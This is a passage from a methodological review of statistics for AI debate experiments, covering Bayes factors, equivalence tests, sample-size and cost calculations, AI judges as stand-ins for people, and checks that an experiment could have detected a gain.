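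For equivalence, one hypothesis can be that the gain lies inside the ROPE and the other that it lies outside. This is an interval null. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the Bayes factor. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) uses the link between the two methods to compute Bayes factors from the simulated draws that standard Bayesian software already produces. For the GPT-4 data with flat priors and a ROPE of ±10 points, the calculation is

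Bayes factor = (0.87/0.13) / (0.19/0.81) ≈ 28

Alternatively, the null can be a point null, that the gain is exactly zero. The Bayes factor for this null is the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density at zero, both calculated without giving zero any extra prior probability. With the flat priors, it is 6.0 to 1 in favor of zero.

| Prior for the gain | Bayes factor for a gain inside ±10 | Bayes factor for a gain of exactly zero |
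|---|---|---|
| Flat for each accuracy | 28 | 6.0 |
| Sceptical, 0 ± 5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| From human experts, 10 ± 5.4 | 8 | 3.6 |

The same data give "strong" evidence for equivalence with flat priors but barely "positive" evidence with the sceptical one. A Bayes factor compares how well each hypothesis, averaged over its prior, predicted the data. Flat priors spread the alternative over differences as large as 50 or 70 points, which predicted these data very badly, so equivalence looks good by comparison. Under the sceptical prior, the alternative consists mostly of differences just over 10 points, which are much harder to rule out.

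The two nulls can lead to opposite conclusions, especially in large samples. In a mathematics comparison by Elasky and colleagues, the gain was 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from +1.0 to +4.1. With a normal prior centered on zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, the evidence is about 10 to 1 against a gain of exactly zero and more than 1,000 to 1 in favor of a gain inside ±5 points. Both results are right because the gain is real but negligible.

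In small samples the mismatch can go the other way. For GPT-4, the flat priors give odds of 6 to 1 in favor of an effect of exactly zero, but they also give a 45% chance that debate changed accuracy by more than 5 points. An abstract might report the point-null Bayes factor of 6 as "moderate evidence that debate makes no difference", which would mislead anyone who cared about a 5-point change. The interval null is almost always the relevant one for a decision about debate.

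### Do Bayes factors detect equivalence better?

In *Decisions About Equivalence*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2021) compared TOST, Kruschke's rule and the interval Bayes factor on two-group experiments. They used 50, 100, 250 or 500 people per group, true differences from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations, and equivalence bounds of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. When judges are about 78% accurate, those bounds are roughly 4, 8 and 12 percentage points. They ran TOST at the 5% level, used a 95% HDI for Kruschke's rule, and required the Bayes factor to exceed 3 or 10.

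With small samples, TOST and Kruschke's rule never declared equivalence, even when the true difference was zero. With 100 people per group, for example, the standard error is 0.14 standard deviations, which is too large for TOST to declare equivalence at bounds of ±0.2, whatever the observed difference. Linde and his co-authors concluded that both methods generally need more than 250 people per group to be useful at bounds of ±0.2 or ±0.3. The Bayes factor detected equivalence more often, and they recommended it, particularly for researchers who can't collect large samples.

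It also declared equivalence more often when the difference was large enough to matter. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, point out that false-positive rates in the original simulations exceeded 60% for both thresholds when the bounds were ±0.1 and the prior had its middle width. They repeated the study with 25,000 simulated datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of settings, and adjusted the Bayesian methods so that each wrongly declared equivalence 5% of the time when the true difference was exactly at the bound. They also added Romano's more powerful test.

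After this adjustment, the Bayes factor, Kruschke's rule and Romano's test were almost indistinguishable at every sample size, and the width of the prior no longer mattered. TOST remained weaker in small samples. Depending on the settings, a 5% error rate required a Bayes factor threshold between 4 and 196, and an HDI containing between 34% and 94% of the posterior instead of 95%. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that the apparent advantage of Bayes factors came from accepting more false positives.

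In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues replied that this has little bearing on how researchers use the methods. They have a point, since hardly anyone adjusts a Bayes factor in this way and people do use thresholds of 3 and 10. But for debate research, this makes the warning more important. With flat priors and a ROPE of ±10 points, the prior odds of equivalence are 0.23, so a Bayes factor of 3 gives posterior odds of only 0.7, and a researcher using that threshold would declare equivalence when its probability was 41%. With a threshold of 10, the probability would be 70%. For GPT-4 with a ROPE of ±5 points, the Bayes factor is about 11, which is above both thresholds, but the probability that the difference is inside the ROPE is 55%.

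A sensible threshold takes the prior odds and the costs of mistakes into account. If a false claim of equivalence is k times as harmful as a missed one, the average loss is smallest when the researcher claims equivalence only if

Bayes factor > k / (prior odds of equivalence)

With k = 19 and the flat priors, the Bayes factor threshold at ±10 points is 19/0.23, or about 81, and the GPT-4 result of 28 is well below it. Requiring a Bayes factor above this threshold is the same as requiring a 95% posterior probability inside the ROPE, so a researcher who reports that probability doesn't need the Bayes factor to make the decision.

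In *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, Göppert, Meyen and Franz reran the simulations and counted undecided results separately from evidence against equivalence. The interval Bayes factor was undecided more often when the conditions really differed than when they were equivalent, which biases it towards equivalence. Changing the thresholds by the same amount in both directions did not remove the bias. Kruschke's rule did not have this bias, nor did the same rule with a confidence interval.

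### What the Bayesian route offers, and its price

The clearest benefit of a Bayesian analysis is that it gives a direct answer. "There is an 87% probability that the two accuracies differ by less than 10 points" is easier to use than a pair of p-values, and a developer can combine that probability with the benefits and drawbacks of debate. But the statement is incomplete without the prior. Patra and Jha note that Bayesian probabilities are only as good as the prior and the model behind them.

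Bayesian methods also make it easy to combine experiments, because the posterior from one can serve as the prior for the next. Suppose a second experiment as precise as the GPT-4 comparison found a gain of 1 point. With flat priors, neither experiment alone would satisfy Kruschke's rule at ±10. Combining them gives an average gain of −0.6 points and an interval from −9.4 to +8.3, which satisfies the rule. An ordinary meta-analysis would give nearly the same interval.

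This calculation assumes that the true gain is the same in both experiments. Studies of debate differ in their questions, experts and judges, so a hierarchical model that lets the gain vary from study to study is more realistic. With only two or three studies, the data barely show how much the gain varies, so the prior for that variation largely determines how far results from one study apply to another. The human-expert prior in the table is an extreme case, because it assumes the same true gain for debates between people and debates between copies of GPT-4.

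The third attraction is that researchers can add judges as they go. Ordinary tests need a sample size fixed in advance or a correction for each interim look. In simulations by Patra and Jha, testing for an effect 100 times during a study and stopping at the first p below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies. A posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on the reason for stopping, so a team with 12 judges and too wide an interval can recruit another 10 and update the posterior.

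This freedom to stop at any time does not keep the error rate at 5%. With flat priors, the posterior tails nearly match the one-sided p-values. A team that checks after every session and stops once the probability inside the ROPE reaches 95% will therefore claim equivalence more than 5% of the time when the true gain is exactly at the bound. Its claims would be right at least 95% of the time only if true gains across many experiments were distributed as the prior assumes. Stopping when the interval reaches a planned width is safer, because that rule depends much less on whether the result looks like equivalence. A team that needs a guaranteed error rate with unlimited looks can use e-values instead.

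The main drawback of the Bayesian methods is having to defend a prior to readers who may suspect that the researcher chose it to get the result. The simplest protection is to record the prior alongside the equivalence bounds before the first session, and to also publish the results under at least one other prior.

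## How many judgments an equivalence claim needs

Before the first session, researchers can calculate how many judgments TOST will need. The number depends mostly on the equivalence bounds, and halving the bounds quadruples it.

### From bounds to sample size

TOST passes at the 5% level when the observed gain lies at least 1.645 standard errors inside each bound. Suppose the bounds are −Δ and +Δ and debate really makes no difference. In 80% of experiments, the observed gain will then fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero, with 10% of experiments above that range and 10% below it. TOST therefore passes 80% of the time (80% power) if Δ equals 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors. Substituting the formula for the standard error, with n judgments in each arm, gives

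n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × ( a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂) ) / Δ²

With 80% accuracy in both arms and bounds of ±5 points, the formula gives 8.56 × 0.32 / 0.05², or about 1,100 judgments per arm. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (Glimm, Yau and Woehling, 2019) uses the corresponding formula for comparing two averages.

The non-superiority test can fail only when the observed gain is too high, so the entire 20% chance of failure can be on that side. This replaces 1.282 with 0.842, and the requirement falls to 791 judgments per arm. A full TOST planned with 0.842 by mistake will have only 60% power.

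Showing equivalence within 5 points does not take many more judgments than detecting a gain of 5 points. An ordinary test for that gain needs about 1,000 judgments per arm under the usual formula for two proportions, which *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives along with many variants. Both tasks need many judgments because 5 points is a small difference.

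| Judgments per arm | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for TOST to be able to pass | 87 | 346 | 962 |
| Non-superiority test, no true gain | 198 | 791 | 2,200 |
| TOST, no true difference | 274 | 1,100 | 3,040 |
| TOST, true difference of 1 point | 285 | 1,290 | 4,950 |
| TOST, true difference of 2 points | 323 | 2,200 | 19,800 |
| TOST, no true difference, design effect of 1.5 | 411 | 1,640 | 4,570 |

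*Accuracy is about 80%, the error rate is 5%, and power is 80% except in the first row.*

The first row comes from the requirement that Δ be larger than 1.645 standard errors, which the GPT-4 comparison failed to meet at ±10.

Planners usually assume that the true difference is zero, which is optimistic if they expect debate to help a little. For any true gain δ, the power is approximately

power = Φ( (Δ − δ)/standard error − 1.645 ) − Φ( (−Δ − δ)/standard error + 1.645 )

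As *A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions* (2018) notes, this generally has no closed-form solution for n. A computer can search for the answer instead. In R:

```
power <- function(n, gain, bound, acc = 0.8) {
  se <- sqrt(2 * acc * (1 - acc) / n)
  pnorm((bound - gain)/se - 1.645) - pnorm((-bound - gain)/se + 1.645)
}
uniroot(function(n) power(n, 0.01, 0.05) - 0.8, c(400, 100000))$root
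```

The last line gives the 1,290 in the table. If debate truly raises accuracy by 2 points, the requirement at ±5 doubles, because the true gain is only 3 points below the upper bound. The non-superiority test also needs 2,200 judgments in that case. If debate instead lowers accuracy by 2 points, that test needs only about 400.

The number of judgments needed also depends on how accurate the judges are. With a margin of ±5 points and no true difference, TOST requires about 620 judgments per arm if judges are 90% accurate and 1,640 if they are 60% accurate. A pilot study can give a rough estimate of accuracy, but a cautious planner will assume a value somewhat closer to 50%.

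### What the human studies collected

The next table shows how often studies the size of Michael et al. and Khan et al. would pass each test if debate made no difference, accuracy were 80% and all judgments were independent. Judges in the Khan study made 161 mistakes in 953 test-phase judgments. Given accuracies of 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy, this implies that the judgments were split roughly evenly between the two.

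| Comparison | Judgments per arm | TOST at ±10 | TOST at ±5 | Non-superiority at 10 | Non-superiority at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts | 87 and 76 | 0% | 0% | 48% | 20% |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 154 and 96 | 22% | 0% | 61% | 25% |
| Khan and colleagues | About 476 each | 97% | 22% | 99% | 61% |

Neither team set out to show equivalence. A study the size of Khan et al. could support a claim of equivalence at ±10 points, but none of these studies could reliably support one at ±5. The human experiments of Carro and colleagues are even smaller, with 507 decisions across all five, although each participant judged only one debate.

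Power calculations are for planning a study and can mislead when used to interpret its results. The confidence interval shows which gains the data exclude. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports two non-significant gains in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The standard errors were about 1.2 and 1.7 points, so an ordinary test had 80% power to detect gains of about 3.3 and 4.6 points. The paper therefore concludes that there was "no debate lift larger than ∼3–5 pp". This is right because the 95% intervals end at +3.7 and +3.1, but the power calculation doesn't establish it. If the second gain had been 3 points with the same standard error, it would still have been non-significant (p = 0.08), but its interval would have extended to +6.3, so the data would not have excluded a gain above 5 points.

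### What a ±5-point study would cost

Khan and colleagues paid judges $35 an hour, and each judgment took at least 9.3 minutes on average. If AI models write the arguments, the judges' wages for a ±5-point study come to roughly

cost per judgment = 9.3/60 × $35 = $5.40

total = 2 × 1,096 × $5.40 = about $11,800

The same calculation gives about $3,000 at ±10 points and $33,000 at ±3. These estimates are low because 9.3 minutes is a minimum and the wages exclude recruitment, software and the researchers' time. A design effect of 1.5 raises the ±5 figure to about $17,800.

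Many research groups can afford these wages, but suitable questions may be harder to find. A judge who has seen one question about a story may already know something relevant to the next, so Khan and colleagues gave each judge only one question per story. This and their other filters left 200 usable questions for all the human experiments. For a ±5-point study, each of 21 judges would have to answer about 104 questions, which would take nine weeks at the test phase's pace of 47 questions in four weeks. For ±3 points, each would have to answer 290 questions, more than the 200 available.

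With human experts, a debate occupies three people and a consultancy two, so the wage bill is at least 2.5 times as high as for judges alone, or about $30,000. That minimum assumes that the experts work no longer than the judge and that reading the story takes no time. Michael and colleagues completed 413 sessions in seven months. At that rate, the 2,192 sessions for a ±5-point study would take about three years.

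### Getting by with fewer judgments

Recruiting more judges and having each serve in both arms is often the most useful step. If judges serve in only one arm and the correlation between judgments by the same judge (ρ) is 0.05, ten judges provide no more information than 10/0.05 = 200 independent judgments, however many sessions they complete. With that little information, TOST at ±5 points could never pass.

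Khan and colleagues avoided this by rotating questions and protocols among the judges, so each judge served about equally under every protocol. Suppose ρ is still 0.05 and the correlation between a judge's answers in different arms is 0.04. With 21 judges, a ±5-point study then needs about 4,360 judgments in total, or 207 per judge. With 50 judges it needs about 2,670, or 53 per judge. Rutterford and colleagues warn that calculations based on average group size, here the average number of judgments per judge, underestimate the required sample when group sizes vary.

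Pairing reduces the requirement further when the same judge can answer each question under both conditions. If there is no true difference and a share d of the answers changes between right and wrong, the number of questions is

n = 8.56 × d / Δ²

If 15% of answers change, a ±5-point test needs about 510 questions, each answered twice. People remember the first session, so this design mainly suits AI judges and before-and-after comparisons. With human judges, researchers can give the same questions to different people in each arm, so neither arm gets easier questions.

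Each judgment takes less time when the transcript is fixed. In the static debates run by Khan and colleagues, judges read a finished transcript, while in the interactive ones they could comment between rounds and had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. Accuracy was identical in the two formats, with about 238 judgments in each. If the judgments are independent, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly ±4.9 points, so using fixed transcripts probably lowers accuracy by less than 5 points. Researchers could save more work by showing one transcript to several judges, but a weak argument would then mislead all of them, so their judgments would be correlated. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for each judgment.

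Judges' prior answers can also help if they predict the final ones. Adjusting for the prior answer as a covariate reduces the required number of judgments by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between prior and final correctness. With r = 0.4, the requirement at ±5 falls from 1,100 to about 920 per arm. Subtracting the prior answer from the final one is riskier, because it reduces the variance only if r is above 0.5, and with r = 0.2 it raises the requirement by 60%. Neither method helps much on questions about hidden stories. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so the prior answers had almost no variation to adjust for.

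Sequential designs, in which researchers analyse the data at planned points and may stop early, save judgments mainly when debate makes a difference. Suppose a team tests for equivalence after 650 judgments per arm and again after 1,300, and runs each test at 2.5% to keep the total error rate at 5%. If debate makes no difference, power is 80%, but the first test shows equivalence only 23% of the time, so the team needs an average of about 1,150 judgments per arm, slightly more than the 1,100 for a single test. If the first analysis instead shows a gain of 10 points, the team can give up on equivalence and save half the judgments. Stopping for that reason never increases the risk of a false equivalence claim.

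Teams may want to adjust the sample size midway without comparing the arms, by estimating the variance from the combined data. Glimm and colleagues found that this can produce too many false equivalence claims. A real difference between the arms increases the combined variance, so a low estimate tends to occur when the observed difference is small, and the study then stops while the data favor equivalence. In their simulations, the problem appeared when the bound was between about 0.8 and 1.5 standard deviations. For judges who are 80% accurate, a bound of 5 points is only 0.125 standard deviations, and a true difference of that size increases the combined variance by just 0.4%. Debate researchers can therefore use this adjustment with little risk.

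Researchers could also pool several studies. Three studies the size of Khan et al., or about ten the size of the human-expert comparison in Michael et al., would provide enough judgments for ±5 points if the true gain were the same in every study. If the true gain varied between studies with a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would need six studies the size of Khan et al. They would need at least four even if each study were infinitely large.

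### AI judges as substitutes

Using AI judges removes most of the cost of collecting judgments. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges, about 150 times as many as by people. If researchers divided 75,000 independent judgments between two arms, TOST would have 80% power at bounds of less than ±1 point, but the result would not necessarily apply to human judges.

Human and AI judges can respond very differently to debate. In Khan et al., debate's gain over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 points for AI judges, who did much worse in consultancy. In Carro et al., by contrast, people gained 16.3 points over their prior answers, while most AI judges showed no comparable gain. AI judges also differed from one another. After debates, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Averaging the two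 gives a change of −0.4 points, which could look like equivalence even though neither judge's change was close to zero. AI judges may have gained less than people partly because of their high starting accuracy, since a judge that begins at 85% can gain at most 15 points.

The choice of AI judge can decide an experiment's outcome even when the debates are identical. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a smaller and a larger judge from the same model family on the same transcripts, which covered 976 programming problems. Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy was 14.0 points with the smaller judge but 3.3 with the larger one, because the larger judge did much better in consultancy and about the same in debate. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions cut its gain to 7.3 points. An equivalence claim based on AI judges should therefore name the model and the instructions,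 and should not extend to human judges without separate evidence.

Some evidence suggests that AI models can stand in for people in related tasks. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches as well as the raters agreed with one another, and sometimes better. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people. A harsh judge may still measure the accuracy gain correctly if it is equally harsh in both arms, but it will not if it is harsher on consultants than on debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tried to make AI judges more like people by giving each one the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant. That may bring individual answers closer to human ones, but researchers would still have to check whether the accuracy gain matches the gain for human judges.

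*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a non-inferiority test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test replaces one human label per item with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each used its best prompting method, and the results depended strongly on the task. For debate experiments, passing would be encouraging but insufficient, because the test measures agreement between annotators and not the effect of debate on accuracy.

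Researchers can directly test whether the accuracy gain is the same for AI judges as for people. Even with unlimited AI judgments, the standard error of the difference between the two gains is at least as large as that of the human gain. Showing that the gains agree within 5 points therefore takes about 1,100 human judgments per arm, as many as the human study that the AI judges were supposed to replace. Validating an AI judge saves human judgments only if researchers can reuse it in later experiments, and they would have to assume that it still matches people when the debaters or questions change.

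AI judges can still reduce the number of human judgments a study needs. Researchers can have a model judge a large set of transcripts, ask people to judge a random sample of them, and use that sample to correct the model's measured accuracy in each arm. With the best weighting, the number of human judgments needed again falls by a fraction r², where r is now the correlation between human and AI correctness on the same transcript. If r is 0.5 in both arms, a ±5-point study needs about 820 human judgments per arm instead of 1,100. Researchers have to correct debate and consultancy separately, because a model may judge like people in one arm and not in the other.

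## Checking that the experiment could have shown a gain

A study with 1,100 judgments per arm can pass TOST at ±5 points and still lead to the wrong conclusion about debate, because a large sample only makes the estimate more precise. If the judges weren't reading, or the debaters had nothing useful to contribute, debate and consultancy would give similar accuracies even if debate works well under better conditions.

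Drug regulators use the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. This definition is in the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which regulators in Europe and Japan also adopted. A trial that finds a difference has shown that it can detect one, but when a trial finds no difference, readers need other evidence that it could have. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the standard example of patients doing equally well on a new drug and an established one, which means either that both drugs worked or that neither did. Under US rules since 1985, companies that claim similarity should assess whether their study could have detected a difference.

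Careless work tends to hide differences. This usually hurts researchers who hope to find a difference, but it can give researchers who hope to show equivalence the result they want. The 2001 guideline points out that the second group therefore has less reason to prevent careless work.

### How guessing shrinks a gain

Suppose attentive judges are right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, as in the human sessions run by Michael and colleagues. If 30% of the judgments in each arm are random guesses, half of those guesses will be right:

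debate: 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 50 = 73.8%

consultancy: 0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 50 = 66.8%

The true gain is 10 points, but the measured gain averages only 7. TOST cannot correct for this, because its 5% error rate holds only if the measured gain equals the true gain on average. The table shows how often TOST would wrongly classify the true gain as negligible at bounds of ±10, with 1,100 independent judgments per arm.

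| Judgments that are guesses | Debate | Consultancy | Measured gain (points) | Chance of a false equivalence claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 74.0% | 10 | 5% |
| 10% | 80.6% | 71.6% | 9 | 14% |
| 30% | 73.8% | 66.8% | 7 | 46% |
| 50% | 67.0% | 62.0% | 5 | 79% |

Collecting more data makes the problem worse. With 5,000 judgments per arm and 30% guessing, the chance of a false claim of equivalence rises to 95%, because the larger sample lets the test reliably show that a 7-point gain is below the 10-point margin. Guessing also adds noise, which makes equivalence harder to show, but it raises the standard error only from 1.7 to 1.9 points.

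Dividing 7 by 0.7 recovers the true gain of 10 points only if researchers know the share of guesses and it is the same in both arms. If judges guessed 10% of the time in debates and 30% in consultancies, the measured gain would be 13.8 points, which is larger than the true gain. The FDA's 2016 guidance warns that researchers usually cannot adjust for poor quality afterwards.

### What else can hide a gain

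| Fault | Share of the true gain that remains | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Judges guess in a share g of sessions | 1 − g | Both accuracies move towards 50%, and judges fail attention checks |
| A share u of questions has no clear answer | 1 − u | People who have read the text disagree |
| A share m of questions has the wrong answer marked as correct | 1 − 2m | People who have read the text reject the marked answer |
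| A share e of questions is so easy that judges are always right | 1 − e | Unaided judges score well above 50% |
| Judges look up the answer in a share s of sessions | 1 − s | Accuracy is suspiciously high in every arm |
| Judges end sessions too early | Varies | Many mistakes come after a single round |
| Debaters are weak | Varies | Arguments contain little new evidence and few replies |
| The consultant lies badly | Varies | Judges do as well against false answers as with true ones |

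*The formulas assume two possible answers and the same fault rate in both arms.*

A wrongly labelled question reduces the measured gain twice as much as one the judge can only guess at, because a better-informed judge is more likely to choose the right answer and have it marked wrong. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the marked answer was correct. The debaters rated it wrong or probably wrong 3% of the time and completely arguable 10% of the time. If debate has no effect on arguable questions, the measured gain shrinks to 1 − (2 × 0.03) − 0.10 = 0.84 of its size on sound questions, so a gain of 10 points would appear as 8.4.

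Khan and colleagues removed many such questions beforehand. They kept a question only if all the unhurried readers found it answerable and unambiguous, fewer than half of the hurried readers got it right, and answering it required more than a sentence or so of context. They also removed questions with answers such as "all of the above", which make little sense when the judge sees only two options.

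Judges who have the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate. In earlier work, Khan and his co-authors had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten question sets. On nine of the ten, it was less accurate than when it answered alone. Parrish and colleagues' judges, who could skim the story, may also have ignored the arguments. Hiding the text may not prevent this, because anyone can find the stories used in the later experiments on the Project Gutenberg website.

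Ending a session early mainly harms debate, because the opponent loses the chance to reply. In the human debates run by Michael and his co-authors, a third of the judges' mistakes came after a single round or immediately after the judge switched sides. The published percentages are consistent with 24 mistaken debates, of which eight ended too early, and 25 mistaken consultancies, of which up to three did. If another round had corrected all of these mistakes, accuracy would have been 90% in debate and 77% in consultancy. Debate's advantage would have risen from about 10 to 12.5 points, so early endings probably reduced the measured gain by only about 2 points.

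Weak arguments for the correct answer were a larger problem. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater left out important evidence from the story. Khan and his co-authors, who used AI debaters, found poorly chosen quotations in 67% of their mistaken debates.

### What went wrong with GPT-4

The GPT-4 sessions of Michael and colleagues had two of these faults. The first was weak debating. This shows most clearly in the quotations, which were the only evidence that judges could trust.

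| Experts | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | Quoted material that was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, debate | 127 | 35% |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 169 | 26% |
| People, debate | 362 | 3% |
| People, consultancy | 402 | 2% |

GPT-4 gave judges less than half as much new evidence per round as people did, even though it was instructed not to reuse a quotation. Judges also rated it lower on how well it answered its opponent's arguments, giving it an average of 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

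The judges' scores also suggest that they learned little from these sessions. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. The average was −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies, against −0.89 in human debates. Judges chose the right answer in nearly 80% of the GPT-4 sessions, but they were so confident when wrong that they would have scored better on average by stopping at the start with 50% on each answer.

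The second fault was in the consultancy baseline, where GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often with dishonest consultants (87%) than with honest ones (74%). Judges learned to ask it for a summary of the whole story or for the case for the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. With dishonest human consultants, judges were right only 60% of the time. If GPT-4 had lied that well and nothing else had changed, accuracy in consultancy would have been (74 + 60)/2 = 67%, and the 78% in debate would have looked like an 11-point gain. However, a better liar would also have argued better for the wrong side in debates, so the real gain might have been smaller.

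The same experiment also included something close to a positive control, an arm that should show an effect if the experiment works. When human experts argued instead of GPT-4, judges from the same group were 10 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, using the same kind of questions and the same software. The questions and judges were therefore probably good enough for a gain to show, so GPT-4's performance is the most likely explanation for the null result. This evidence is not conclusive, because the human debates began about five months before the GPT-4 sessions and the difference between the human and GPT-4 gains is not statistically significant.

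### From these debaters to debate in general

An experiment that finds no gain with its particular debaters does not show that debate offers no gain, just as a failed trial at a very low dose does not show that a drug is useless. In its 2001 guideline, the FDA advises checking whether the dose of an apparently inferior treatment was too low, and testing several doses if necessary. To explain their own result, Michael and his co-authors similarly suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive as well as people, or that their instructions had not brought out its full ability.

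Later evidence supports the second explanation as well as the first. In their first pilot experiment, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4, without the methods they later used to make it more persuasive. Debate beat consultancy in that pilot, which covered 32 questions and 567 human judgments. The null result therefore may not even hold for GPT-4 in general. The pilot set no word limits, so its debates may have helped partly by giving judges more to read. But debate stayed ahead in later experiments in which the consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater.

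Debater skill seems to affect judge accuracy in both debate and consultancy. Khan and his co-authors ran a tournament among 20 AI debaters, with an AI judge. The judge was more accurate in debates when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate in consultancies when the consultants were more persuasive. Human judges were also less accurate in debates with two weaker debaters than with any version of GPT-4. A result from the least skilled debaters is therefore little evidence about the most skilled. A gain that stayed negligible as debaters improved over a wide range would be much stronger evidence against debate.

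A convincing null result in one setting disproves the claim that debate always helps, but it can't show that debate never helps, because a convincing gain in any other setting would disprove that. People have gained from debates about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and about unfamiliar technologies in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. A null result in one setting may still be all that a developer needs, if they plan to use the same debaters and instructions. An abstract should therefore name the debaters, as in "GPT-4 debates, with these instructions, raised accuracy by less than 10 points".

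### Controls and checks

The best remedy is to add an arm that should raise accuracy. Drug researchers do this with a three-arm trial that compares the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), its advantage should also be about as large as in earlier trials.

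For debate, the most dependable positive control is to let some judges read the whole text. If they are no more accurate than unaided judges, the fault lies in the questions, the labels or the judges, and the experiment could hardly have detected a gain from debate. If unaided judges reach 60% accuracy and those who read the text reach 89%, the control needs only about 150 judgments in each of these two arms for a 90% chance of showing that the gap is larger than 15 points.

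Debates between skilled people test whether judges can learn from an argument, which full access to the text does not, but they take much more work. Detecting a 10-point gain over consultancy with 80% power takes about 260 sessions in each arm, or nearly nine months at the pace of Michael and colleagues. Debates are also less dependable, since Parrish and colleagues found no gain from arguments that people had written. Even a good trial can fail to show the benefit of an effective treatment. According to the FDA's 2016 guidance, the largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no benefit, although the other trials all favored aspirin. It takes less work to show judges finished transcripts from a study that did find a gain.

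Attention checks can be short transcripts in which one quotation settles the question. With two possible answers, a judge who guesses passes half the time, so a 15% failure rate on a single check suggests that about 30% of judges are guessing. Only one guesser in eight would pass three checks. Researchers should run the checks before assigning judges to arms, because excluding people later could leave different kinds of judge in each arm. Khan and colleagues reduced 30 judges to 21 according to how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. They did not use the correct answers to choose judges, since doing so could have inflated accuracy.

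Researchers can measure a debater's skill by counting its new quotations or how often it wins. Khan and his co-authors converted win rates into Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. The three debaters they used with human judges were rated 141, 79 and −60, but the judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker ones. These ratings came from AI judges, so researchers should confirm them with some human judgments. They should also count how often an expert concedes. When an expert defending the wrong answer concedes, accuracy rises without any real oversight, so concessions can hide a gain if they happen in consultancy and create a false one if they happen in debate.

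Carro and colleagues cite a finding by Elasky and colleagues that when the judge and the debaters see the same material, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Can these checks explain away any null result?

A defender of debate could use this list to dismiss every null result by blaming weak debaters, tired judges or easy questions. Some flaw will always turn up, and few people search as hard for flaws in a positive result. The explanation for the GPT-4 result is open to this objection because Michael and his co-authors set no minimum standard for the debaters in advance. If GPT-4 debates had shown a 10-point gain, hardly anyone would have rejected it because of repeated quotations.

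Part of this asymmetry is justified, since a real gain proves that the experiment could detect one. Researchers can remove the rest by setting the checks, the thresholds and the consequences of failure before the first session. The EMA draft likewise calls for the trial protocol to include the assessment of assay sensitivity. The thresholds below are examples.

| Check | Threshold | If it fails |
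|---|---|---|
| Question audit | Two readers of the full text agree with the marked answer | Drop the question before any session |
| Attention | Three correct answers out of three before assignment | Replace the judge |
| Debater skill, in pilot transcripts | At least 300 new quoted characters per round, with under 10% repeated | Improve the debaters, or limit the claim to weak ones |
| Session length | At least two rounds, and one more after any change of mind | The software keeps the session open |
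| Informed minus unaided accuracy | 90% interval entirely above 15 points | Report any null result as inconclusive |

The first three checks are finished before anyone knows how debate compares with the baseline, and the software enforces the fourth, so nobody can use these four to explain away a null result afterwards. Only the last check can invalidate a null result after the data are collected, and it doesn't depend on the results of the debates. If the experiment passes, defenders of debate have to accept the null result for those debaters and questions, but a failure gives them no evidence that debate works.

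Researchers should keep the list of checks short and the thresholds modest. If a sound experiment has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. If its chance of passing each check is 98%, its chance of passing all five is 90%.

"The debaters were too weak" is the hardest excuse to rule out, because one can always imagine a stronger debater. Defenders of debate should say before the experiment which existing debaters would be good enough for a fair test. If they cannot name any, their claim is about future systems, and developers can still use a null result with the best current debaters to judge what to expect from debate today.

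## What published human-judge studies claimed and what their data support

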